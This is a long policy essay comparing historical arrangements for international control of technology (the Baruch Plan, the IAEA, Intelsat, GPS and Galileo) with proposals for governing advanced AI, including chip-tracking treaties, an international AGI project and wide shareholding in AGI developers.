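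Either side would find it hard to raise the other's confidence, because the temptation to stop comes after the partner has made its concessions. If the United States valued its bombs at 15 units and completed control at only 10, it would do better to stop after the survey. Moscow could work this out in advance and refuse the survey. This is the commitment problem that Fearon later described, and no voting rule in the commission would have solved it.

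Smaller steps might have helped. If the two sides had split the exchange into ten rounds, each trading a tenth of the Soviet sites for a tenth of the American bombs, neither would have had much at stake in any one round. But they would have had to agree on what a fair trade was, and they disagreed about how strong each of them was and how much each would lose at each stage. The last rounds would also have mattered much more than the first. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, so a tenth of its stock was one or two, and it would have kept its monopoly until it gave up the last of them.

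Inspection was another obstacle. American officers wanted to know what the Soviets could build, and the surprise Soviet atomic test of 1949 shows that they had reason to worry. Stalin's government thought that letting foreigners move around the country was itself a serious danger. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the Americans enough information without the Soviets seeing it as a threat to their state's existence. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms control generally. In 1946 it was the Soviet Union, the weaker state, that feared exposure.

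### Whether either side meant to agree

The record suggests that some Americans were sincere about international control, that several of the most powerful were not strongly committed to it, and that the Soviets never expected their own plan to succeed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, issued as the United States prepared for a second round of arms talks with Moscow, calls the plan an early and serious attempt at control. The historian Shane Maddock is much harsher, suggesting that Baruch may have designed it as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose view falls between these two, find every sign that the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed in it, while Baruch was at best weakly committed to international control.

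Baruch and his team seem to have thought their plan offered the largest concessions the United States could safely make. They preferred no deal to a weaker one, because they expected that without a deal their country would stay dominant in atomic weapons for decades. In terms of the joining model, they had, or thought they had, a very good outside option.

Truman's intentions are harder to judge. In early 1946 he was interested enough to let his officials draft a proposal. Then a Soviet spy ring was exposed, the Soviet Union missed a deadline over Iran, and the diplomat George Kennan argued in a long telegram that the Soviet Union was expansionist by nature. By the middle of the year Truman had decided that concessions would not work, and his administration continued the talks mainly for their propaganda value. That doesn't prove the original offer was insincere, since a sincere government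 might also have given up after those events. Oppenheimer, whose belief in the plan nobody seems to doubt, had given up by the middle of 1947, when he went to Baruch's successor to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks.

Historians believe that the Soviet government offered Gromyko's plan for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. Stalin and Truman both continued their bomb projects throughout. There is much less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they focused on the United States because they had relatively little historical work on the Soviet Union to draw on. They also rely heavily on one book, Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*.

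They conclude that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, so clearer thinking or a better negotiator would not have saved it. That is a strong claim to make from one case, and they warn against reading too much into the outcome, because a single large shock could have changed it. The individual decisions are probably better evidence than the final result.

Those decisions show that many American supporters of international control had other aims in supporting it. Some politicians hoped to reassure a frightened public and to blame the Soviets if the talks failed. Byrnes set up the committee that led to the Acheson-Lilienthal report partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic policy. In 1944 Stimson had wanted political concessions from Moscow in return for atomic information, but in September 1945, just before he retired, he called for a direct agreement with the Soviets.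 He may have seen a chance to leave a legacy at little risk to himself.

Domestic legislation also hindered an international agreement. Congress spent much of 1946 on Senator McMahon's bill, which Truman signed that August as the Atomic Energy Act. Politicians split along party lines over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme, and this split carried over into the debate on international control. Scientists, who were the main lobby for an agreement with Moscow, put most of their effort into the domestic bill.

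Even Britain, the closest ally of the United States, ended up with a separate programme. It had started the first concerted bomb project and then moved its experts into the American one as a junior partner. After Hiroshima, it restarted its own project and tested a bomb in October 1952.

### A lead that seemed longer than it was

American confidence depended on an estimate of how long the monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said 20 years. Bush and Conant had said others could catch up within four years, and the first Soviet test came about four years after the first American one.

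Groves was optimistic because the United States and Britain had been buying up uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that their joint trust controlled 97% of the world's output. He believed that the Soviets had only poor ore and lacked the skill to use it quickly. Because he treated the buying programme as a state secret, few people could question the estimate he based on it, and he could tell opponents that they hadn't seen the evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves.

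Whether the Soviet Union could afford a bomb project could be roughly estimated without secret information. Zaidi and Dafoe report a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that Soviet national income in 1946 was about 14 times the total cost of the American bomb project. The Soviet Union could therefore have paid for the same programme with about 7% of one year's national income, spread over several years.

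Groves also helped the Soviets by accident. He supported the August 1945 publication of a semi-technical official history of the bomb, partly to define what scientists could discuss in public. He thought it would be of little use to Moscow, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

A similar mistake about AI would be harder to make, because anyone can compare Chinese and American models once companies release them. It is still possible, because a few officials may see evidence about unreleased models that others can't. Groves was wrong by a factor of about five, and in the joining model even a small error could reverse the leader's decision.

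### The smaller agency of 1957

The United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, and the IAEA began work five years later with a narrower purpose. A LessWrong post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, describes the agency as a set of partial measures to control the spread of nuclear weapons, much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. Sokolski (2025), in *Early International Nuclear Controls*, places President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme after the Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan. He asks how each plan's drafters imagined the next nuclear war, and how that shaped their views on which materials and activities were safe.

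The International Atomic Energy Agency succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed partly because it required much less of the two superpowers. Joining didn't oblige either of them to disarm, as the world's stock of nuclear weapons shows: it rose from more than 100 in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959, two years after the agency opened. Without that obligation, they no longer had to agree on who would disarm first.

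The two governments' interests had also moved closer together. In 1946 the United States had a nuclear monopoly that the Soviet Union wanted to break. By 1957 both had hydrogen bombs, and each new nuclear power would make both less secure and less influential. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later served the same interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. This explanation fits the order of events, but the order alone doesn't prove it. The shared interest was also not enough to stop every determined state, since France tested a bomb in 1960 and China tested one in 1964.

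Another reason comes from the weapons themselves. A state that can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker gains little from more bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off at that point, whereas nobody has identified a comparable point for AI. Two states that both have enough bombs can therefore ignore small relative gains, but two that expect every improvement in AI to count have reason to worry about each one. If states do expect this, a second leader in AI would not by itself create the kind of common interest that the superpowers had found by the late 1950s.

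Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, credits the Baruch Plan with a lasting influence on nuclear safeguards, the checks meant to keep civilian material out of bombs. But the International Atomic Energy Agency, which states eventually accepted, inspects plants that others own. Oppenheimer's group had rejected inspection alone as too weak, and the stronger body in the earlier plans, which would have owned the plants itself, was never created.

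### An agency and a chip treaty for AI

Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes in some detail what a nuclear-style regime for AI might look like. The proposal starts with national rules for any company that trains a model with more than about 10²⁶ calculations. The company would notify its government before training, protect the model against theft, report how it used its data centres, and submit the finished model for tests. A regulator could eventually refuse permission to train or release the model.

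An International AI Agency would then make the national rules consistent and check that governments applied them. Like the IAEA, on which it is modelled, it would spread the benefits of the technology and guard against misuse. Belfield proposes that it start with joint tests of AI models, build on the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and only then try out inspections of data centres.

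The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give governments a reason to join, because a state without certified rules for frontier AI could not import the most advanced chips. The fourth is a project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together.

The chip agreement would work because so few companies can supply what AI developers need, and inspectors would have far fewer factories to watch than they do for nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods under the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

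The same concentration of chip supply makes the leading state hard to control. States that import chips would have to open their data centres to avoid an import ban, but a leader whose own companies and close allies dominate the supply could ignore the agency and lose very little. Belfield's fourth institution also resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, because agreements with adversaries come last of its five phases. China might reasonably ask, as Wallace did on the Soviets' behalf, what would make the leader continue through the phases once it had what it wanted.

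### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspection has the advantage that material can't be in two places at once. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find only 530 kg, the owner has to account for the other 20 kg. Inspectors can't prove that a small amount is missing, though. If their instruments were accurate only to 1%, a gap of 5 kg could be due to measurement error alone.

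Chips are in some ways easier to track than nuclear material, because each is a separate object. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity, registering it, recording each change of owner and carrying out random audits. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them. If inspectors pick 300 entries at random and ask to see those chips, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the country has moved only 100, the chance falls to about 3%.

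Failing to find 100 chips might not matter much, at least for training. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the hidden 10,000 would need a little over nine months to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶, but 100 would need about 79 years. Such an audit is therefore good at finding the diversions large enough to train a frontier model. Belfield expects the largest training runs to reach 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make them even harder to match with a hidden stock.

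That reassurance depends on Belfield's assumption that progress will keep requiring more computing power. If better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of ten, the hidden 10,000 chips would finish in a month. He accepts that such advances, or methods for training one model across many sites, would weaken the case for the institutions he proposes.

Inspectors would also need to know how owners use their chips. Belfield describes a proposal to send puzzles to randomly chosen chips, which a chip could solve in time only if it wasn't busy with something else. Inspectors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was doing, which would protect commercial secrets. But a chip running an ordinary customer service program and a chip training a forbidden model would both be busy. Inspectors would have to compare the results with the owner's declared use and find another way to check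 the declaration.

Accounting cannot detect the theft of model weights, because copying a model leaves the original in place, whereas stealing 20 kg of uranium leaves a 20 kg gap for an inspector to find. Running a copy also takes far less hardware than training the model did, so the 100 chips that slipped past the audit might be enough. An agency could check only how well the owner guards the weights. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, and when he wrote, no company had reached level three, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Only the top levels are meant to stop a capable foreign state.

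Zaidi and Dafoe expected verification to be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Other states can observe a bomb test or missile deployment from a distance, and controls on nuclear supplies disrupt relatively little industry, whereas AI is already used throughout the economy. Belfield's figures on suppliers suggest that AI hardware, at least, could be easier to control than Zaidi and Dafoe feared, but the difficulty they identified still applies to how the chips are used after delivery.

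### Red lines and a hotline

A September 2026 proposal draws on another nuclear precedent, the arrangements rivals make to avoid starting a war by mistake. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai set it out in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, and wants both governments to adopt a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and set up a military hotline for AI incidents.

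Neither government has endorsed the plan, although in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi had already agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The proposals as reported include no inspecting agency, so neither side would have to reveal its secrets to one. Compliance would also be nearly impossible to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but to tell whether an officer really decided to launch an attack or merely approved a machine's recommendation, they would need to know what happened during a few minutes in a command room. Jiang's shared definition matters because without it both governments could sign the same words and allow very different degrees of automation.

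The hotline doesn't depend on verification in the same way. One government would use it to tell the other that an AI system had acted by accident, or that an investigation was still under way. It would need someone at the other end with permission to talk, and Chinese officials refused to take American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, explains that Chinese officers won't speak to their American counterparts until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. An AI attack on a nuclear command network might leave the two governments only minutes to respond.

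## Communications satellites: Intelsat and the proposal to copy it for AI

In August 1964 the United States and a group of mostly European allies agreed to jointly own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites, through an organisation that became known as Intelsat. Only the United States had launched a communications satellite by then, so this is a rare case of a leading state sharing a technology while its lead was at its greatest. The partners got shares in the system, seats on its governing committee and a promise of better terms later. Some researchers now want governments to build advanced AI in a similar way.

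### Why the United States wanted partners

The United States could have built a global communications satellite system alone. In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to set up the system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors in June 1964, the expected cost of the whole system, and it ordered the first satellite before it had any foreign partners. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar tell this history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They find that Washington committed itself to an international system before consulting any other government and without a serious plan for how one would work.

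Rivalry with the Soviet Union was the first reason. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system. The Americans were behind in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites, so the satellite system offered a quicker victory.

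The government also wanted influence in developing countries, many of them newly independent. It hoped an American-led system would spread American culture, keep these countries from becoming communist and draw them away from their former colonial rulers. A system that Washington imposed on them would have been poor propaganda.

The telephone company AT&T threatened this plan. It handled nearly all international calls from the United States, and in 1960 it told the regulator it intended to build its own global system. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so the system needs many of them and ground stations have to track them. A geostationary satellite orbits much higher and stays above one point on the equator, which allows simpler and cheaper ground stations. AT&T's design suited the busy route between the United States and Europe but offered poor countries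 very little. The State Department also disliked the idea of a company negotiating with foreign governments on such a political matter.

Finally, an international call by satellite needed a ground station at each end, so foreign governments would have to build stations or let Americans build them. These governments also had votes in the international body that allocated radio frequencies. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for talks in Rome that February, called some form of European participation desirable if the system was to be commercially viable.

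These reasons better explain why the United States wanted foreign customers than why it wanted foreign owners. Europeans could have rented channels. According to the position paper, renting would be easier to negotiate and would leave the United States with the most control. Shared ownership came back into the discussion partly because Britain seemed willing to invest. MacAskill and Hadshar are probably right that nobody forced the United States to choose an international system, but its partners had some influence over the form that system took.

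### Sixty-one per cent of the votes

The United States chose its negotiating partners with the voting rules in mind. Within a month of the 1962 law, it had decided to leave out the United Nations and the developing countries, which would probably have wanted one vote per state. It also feared that the Soviet Union would stall any talks at the United Nations. When the Europeans decided to negotiate as a bloc, the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

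Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from its international telephone traffic. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, domestic calls of more than 2,000 km also counted, which raised the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave the United States 61.0% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The European members together had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan shared the remaining 8.5%.

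The committee was supposed to seek unanimity and usually reached it. Otherwise, a simple majority decided ordinary matters, so the United States could win alone as long as members with another 8.5 points attended to make a quorum. Fourteen matters of greater importance, including budgets, large contracts, charges and COMSAT's fee as manager, needed at least 12.5 points on top of the largest member's votes. For some decisions about the first satellites, the 12.5 points fell to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days.

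| Members in favour | Points beyond the US share | Enough at first (12.5)? | Enough after 60 days (8.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| US, Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| US, France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| US, Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the US | None | No | No |

The United States could block any decision, because the other members had only 39 points between them. The Europeans could also block an important decision if they voted together, since the United States could get at most 8.5 points from non-European members. If France alone voted with the United States, that would rise to 14.6 points, enough to pass the decision.

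After 60 days, even a united Europe could not block the decisions covered by the lower requirement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly the 8.5 points that the United States needed, so to block a decision the Europeans had to win over one of the three. Britain had 8.4 points, a tenth of a point too few to give the United States its majority on its own. The negotiators probably did these sums before choosing the thresholds.

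Europe's power to block also shrank as the organisation grew. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, and every founder's share fell in proportion. Once new members held about 4.4%, the United States could reach the 12.5 points without any European vote if all of them and the three other allies supported it.

The treaty gave the United States a starting share of 61.0%, which could never fall below 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83). MacAskill and Hadshar give the starting share as 60.1% and the floor as 50.5%, but a share of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%, so the treaty's figure fits the guaranteed majority better.

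COMSAT managed the system and also cast the American votes on the committee. It therefore controlled most of the votes on its own performance, although its fee was among the matters that needed other members' support.

### A promise to renegotiate

The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they didn't have the technology. Much like the smaller states in Gruber's theory, they had a poor outside option, so they tried to get the best terms they could from the Americans.

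The Europeans' strongest bargaining point was that the American lead wouldn't last. The US State Department expected American bargaining power to be greatest in the system's early years, while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the communications technology. It also expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the temporary one. So the 1964 agreement gave the United States temporary control and required everyone to negotiate new terms later.

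This arrangement dealt with part of the commitment problem by giving the leading state more influence at the start. The United States was in charge when the committee chose a type of satellite, and it successfully pushed for geostationary ones. With that choice made, it could accept losing some influence.

The promise included a timetable. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, the United States then had three months to call a conference, and the members were to aim for new terms by January 1970. The new agreement did not take effect until February 1973. The old one had no expiry date and remained in force until it was replaced, so the United States kept its majority throughout the delay.

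American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible, but they did not necessarily cause the delay. The talks took three full conferences, with several rounds of drafting in between, and two-thirds of the members then had to sign. The United States did eventually accept much worse terms, as it had promised. Even so, an automatic end date for the American majority would have protected the other members better.

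### The terms of 1973

Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator interviewed for the COMSAT History Project, recalled that the main question was how to internationalise a body that had been "very much a creature of the United States". Under the new INTELSAT agreement, signed in 1971, COMSAT's management contract would end after six years and INTELSAT's own director general would take over.

A Board of Governors with about 20 members replaced the old committee. Votes still depended on use, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them, and the other governors shared any excess equally. If the United States accounted for 52% of use on a board of 20, it would give up 12 percentage points, and each of the other 19 governors would get about 0.6 of them.

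When the governors couldn't agree unanimously, a proposal on a matter of substance could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it; or
- all governors except three supported it, however few votes they had.

A member with 40% of the votes could block the first route, because the others had only 60%, but it couldn't block the second alone. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could pass a proposal by the second route, so the United States needed three allies to stop one. To pass its own proposal by the first route, it needed at least three other governors with 26.7% of the votes between them.

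The US government had also worried about an assembly in which every government would have one vote. An internal American memorandum in the National Archives warned that its decisions might hurt the largest users, above all the United States. The final treaty included the assembly but mostly limited it to giving views and recommendations on general policy, leaving contracts, budgets and satellites to the board.

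Members also became freer to build separate systems. Under the new terms, a group of European countries could set up its own international satellites after consulting Intelsat about technical compatibility and possible economic harm, and Intelsat could only make recommendations. This was a real concession, because another American memorandum in the National Archives had advised COMSAT to vote against a proposal to require only consultation.

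The Europeans gained votes in Intelsat faster than they gained access to launch technology. They had no suitable rocket of their own until 1979, and a 1965 presidential order had banned launches of rival communications satellites from the United States. In a letter published by the US State Department, an American official later promised to launch European satellites if Intelsat made no negative finding about them, regardless of how the United States had voted. A European satellite could therefore lose its promised launch because of a finding that was only advisory under the treaty.

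### What each side got

Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that Intelsat broadly achieved what the United States wanted. The evidence is good for speed and coverage but weaker for influence over developing countries. For that, they cite the number of these countries that joined and the worldwide spread of American culture, but American films and music would have spread without Intelsat.

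The Europeans gained a return on their investment, a satellite service, the right to own their ground stations, and technical knowledge. The UK Treaty Series text shows that the United States limited some of these benefits. Members would get contracts roughly in proportion to their shares, but only if their companies' bids matched the others on quality, price and delivery time. They could use inventions from future contracts in the shared system without paying royalties, but had no free right to use them in a competing one. Information about rockets was excluded altogether.

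European governments insisted on negotiating together and resented COMSAT's wish to deal with them one at a time. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, described their irritation in March 1964 in a *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*. The Europeans also objected to an American plan to share the satellites with the US military. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they couldn't join a system if half of it was reserved for American military use. The military eventually built separate satellites.

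Washington said it wanted the Soviet Union to take part, but it didn't want the Soviets to delay the project. When Moscow finally agreed to talk, Chayes recommended waiting until June. According to papers published by the US State Department, he expected the talks with Europe to be far enough along by then that Soviet participation would pose minimal risk.

American support for a single global system later faded. Domestic satellites competed with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and in 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with it internationally. Fibre-optic cables then took much of its telephone business. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same price, so when competition pushed its prices down in rich countries, they fell in poor countries too. The rich countries had less and less reason to support this arrangement, and with the Cold War over,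 the United States no longer needed it to win friends. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat could be a model for governments that decide to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, because the United States might accept terms like those of early Intelsat. They define AGI as AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They do not claim that governments should build it together.

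Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea of copying Intelsat for AI into a draft treaty. The draft is tentative, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong, but it is specific enough to test.

The project would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share sensitive intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is also important to that supply, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

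Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to later members, companies and individuals. Only countries would have votes. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts that because a large lead would allow the project to pause when it needed to.

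Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. More precisely, anyone who wanted to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations would need permission, and would have to accept checks that the model couldn't do much of the work of AI research. This limit is ten times Belfield's, so a cheat would need ten times as many hidden chips to reach it in the same time.

Countries outside the project would have a reason to accept the same limit. If they did, and did not attack the members, they would get:

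- access to some of the project's AI models;
- the right to trade in AI products;
- a share of the profits; and
- a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty.

Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade, so some might comply even though they would rather the project had never existed. For a weak state, the promise about sovereignty is probably the most valuable part of the offer, but it is also the hardest to enforce.

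The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its allies would also have more leverage than the Europeans had in 1964. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is currently the only company that makes some of the machines needed to produce advanced chips. Forethought suggests allies could threaten to withhold such equipment, or even to sell it to China. It admits many of these threats seem far-fetched today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

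### Who could outvote the United States

Most of the project's decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block the United States.

The draft treaty leaves out the founders' part of this rule, which matters because the United States could start with enough votes to make even major decisions alone. The project would sell the last 23% of shares in stages, and shares bought by companies would carry no votes. Before any sales, the United States would have 52 of the 77 percentage points already allocated, or 67.5% of the votes. It would stay at or above two-thirds until other governments had bought more than one point. If companies and private investors bought 22 of the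 23 points, it would keep that power even after all the shares were sold. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 points to reach two-thirds, and the other founders' combined 15 would be just enough.

This calculation assumes that only shares with votes count towards the total. The drafters could avoid the problem by requiring two-thirds of all shares, sold or unsold, or by putting the founders' condition back. Even then, the United States could block every decision. The project would fail on votes and vetoes from the start under the six tests of control in the opening section.

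Forethought's proposal relies on technical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. These safeguards would be weakest while the model was running, because the weights would have to be decrypted and a government that controlled the building might then be able to copy them. The shutdown switches would help only if the other founders noticed in time and the copy wasn't already on other machines.

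Renegotiation also works less well for AGI than it did for satellites. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could expect to negotiate from a stronger position later. An AGI project might instead strengthen its largest member. The draft treaty would keep the first set of terms until five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that is sooner, and by then the other members might have no bargaining power left. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that Washington may be less willing to give up later influence if American dominance is likely to increase. They leave open how the other members could enforce the agreement against one with a decisive advantage.

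### Leaks and the exclusion of China

Sharing a project with more countries gives spies more people and buildings to target. Intelsat could share its technical information fairly freely because armed forces used separate satellites and American export rules kept much of the military technology from Intelsat. Civilian and military uses of advanced AI are harder to separate, because a model that can find flaws in a company's software can also find them in an enemy's. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest admitting only close allies, or giving full access only to a few founders. Either would reduce the risk of leaks but leave most of the world with less say.

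Forethought proposes inviting China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes that the United States would not accept that. China would have to stop training its own frontier models and buy a minority share in a project that its main rival controlled. If China refused, the members would cut off AI trade with it, which would give it another reason to race ahead on its own.

Intelsat did well without the Soviet Union, but that provides little reassurance that an AI project could do well without China. The Soviets were behind in satellite communications and most of their long-distance calls were domestic, whereas China is only months behind the United States in AI. Much of the proposed project's safety benefit comes from having a monopoly, which would give it time to slow down, and a competitor that close could take away most of that time. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that including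 China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but they think a small group of allies is much more feasible. They may be right, but leaving China out would make the project less safe.

### Wide shareholding instead of a treaty

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes an alternative that needs no new international organisation. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, probably in the United States, and people and governments worldwide would buy their shares. Rivals such as China could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The American government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or force foreigners to sell. The companies could put data centres in several countries to make seizure harder.

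Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, points out that investors and courts already understand property rights, whereas a new treaty organisation might take years to negotiate and then work badly. He also thinks foreigners would have less reason to sabotage a company they partly owned, and that powerful American shareholders would have a reason to protect everyone's property rights, including foreigners'.

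Bostrom argues that ownership of AGI would be even more unequal under a project owned by one government than under private shareholding. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the US government took over AGI development and all Americans had an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's population would own the whole project, and the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. This counts against an American national project, but it doesn't show that private shareholding would be fairer than an Intelsat for AGI, in which many governments would own a part.

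Owning shares also doesn't have to give the owner much control. Bostrom suggests that a company might issue shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If it issued 900 one-vote shares, 90 ten-vote shares and 10 of the 1,000-vote shares, the owners of those last 10 would get 1% of the profits but about 85% of the votes. He would like both votes and profits to be widely spread, but suggests that the shares with the most votes could go to founders and other key parties.

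Bostrom concedes that shareholding would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own AI projects. The American government could still stop the company from selling its best models abroad, and would still be the main judge of whether those models were safe. Foreign shareholders could vote at company meetings but would have no right to test a model before its release. If Washington broke its promise and took over the company, the foreign shareholders' governments could seize data centres on their own territory but would have no say over the ones in the United States.

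## Satellite navigation: GPS and Galileo

The United States shared ownership of its communications satellites through Intelsat, but it kept control of satellite navigation. Its military built and ran the Global Positioning System (GPS) and gave civilians everywhere a free signal, which it deliberately made less accurate. European governments asked for a share of control, and when Washington refused, they built their own system, Galileo. China bought into Galileo, lost its place there, and expanded its own system, BeiDou.

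### Blurring the civilian signal

A GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and so how far away the satellite is. It needs four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns: its position in three dimensions and the error in its own cheap clock.

Selective Availability was an error that the military deliberately added to the civilian signals, mainly by making the satellites' clocks seem slightly fast or slow. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a timing error of 150 billionths of a second makes the measured distance wrong by about 45 metres. Military receivers could remove the error.

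The United States turned off Selective Availability on the night of 1 May 2000. The National Geodetic Survey's *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares a day of readings before the change with a day after it, at one station in Kentucky. 95% of the positions fell within 45.0 metres before the change and within 6.3 metres after it. That station corrected for delays in the atmosphere, which most civilian receivers couldn't do. For ordinary users, the government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* predicted that accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20.

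In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), President Clinton gave commercial and security reasons for the decision. In 1996 he had promised to stop degrading the signals by 2006, to encourage civilian use of GPS. By 2000 the military had shown that it could deny the signal in one region without degrading it everywhere, and officials expected the change to do little harm to national security.

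Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected some online theories about other motives, including a wish to undercut the Europeans and a wish to help Vice President Gore's election campaign. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, a paper for a Washington think tank, offers better support for the European explanation. He attributes the early end of Selective Availability partly to commercial users and partly to the threat of Galileo, because officials feared that the blurring gave other countries a reason to build their own systems.

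### Europe asks for a share of control

In 1998 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, held three rounds of talks with the United States about a joint system. The Commission wanted guarantees against disruption, a full part in designing and running the system, and a fair chance for European companies. According to the Commission's *Galileo* (1999), the Americans would not consider joint ownership or a full European role in controlling GPS, mainly for military reasons.

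They did suggest a smaller bargain. If Europe accepted GPS as the world standard, the United States would consider giving Europe a role in civilian operations and in modernising the system. It would also consider promising free access, notice before any withdrawal of the signal, and an end to Selective Availability. Two years later the United States ended Selective Availability without a European commitment to GPS as the standard, though because of Clinton's earlier promise it gave up at most six years of blurring the signal.

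The Commission's main concern was that the United States could withdraw the GPS signal or begin charging for it. Ground stations that knew their own positions could already measure much of the GPS error and broadcast corrections, and Europe was building a network to do this, but better accuracy would not remove that risk. The Commission also worried that GPS worked poorly in cities and the far north, and it wanted European companies to win part of a market that it thought could reach €40 billion by 2005.

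American officials found the fear of a shutdown hard to believe, and Lewis puts the chance that the United States would cut Europe off at nil. But a backup could be worth buying even if Europeans thought a shutdown unlikely. The Commission expected Galileo to cost between €2.2 billion and €2.95 billion. Suppose losing GPS would cost Europe €100 billion. Leaving aside running costs, a €3 billion backup would be worth buying if the chance of that loss over the system's lifetime was above 3%, even if Galileo earned nothing.

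Europe was also in a stronger position than in 1964, when it had no way to launch a rival to Intelsat. It now had its own rockets and a space industry, so it could turn down poor terms. Russia, which had its own navigation system, GLONASS, was offering joint ownership and management of a new one.
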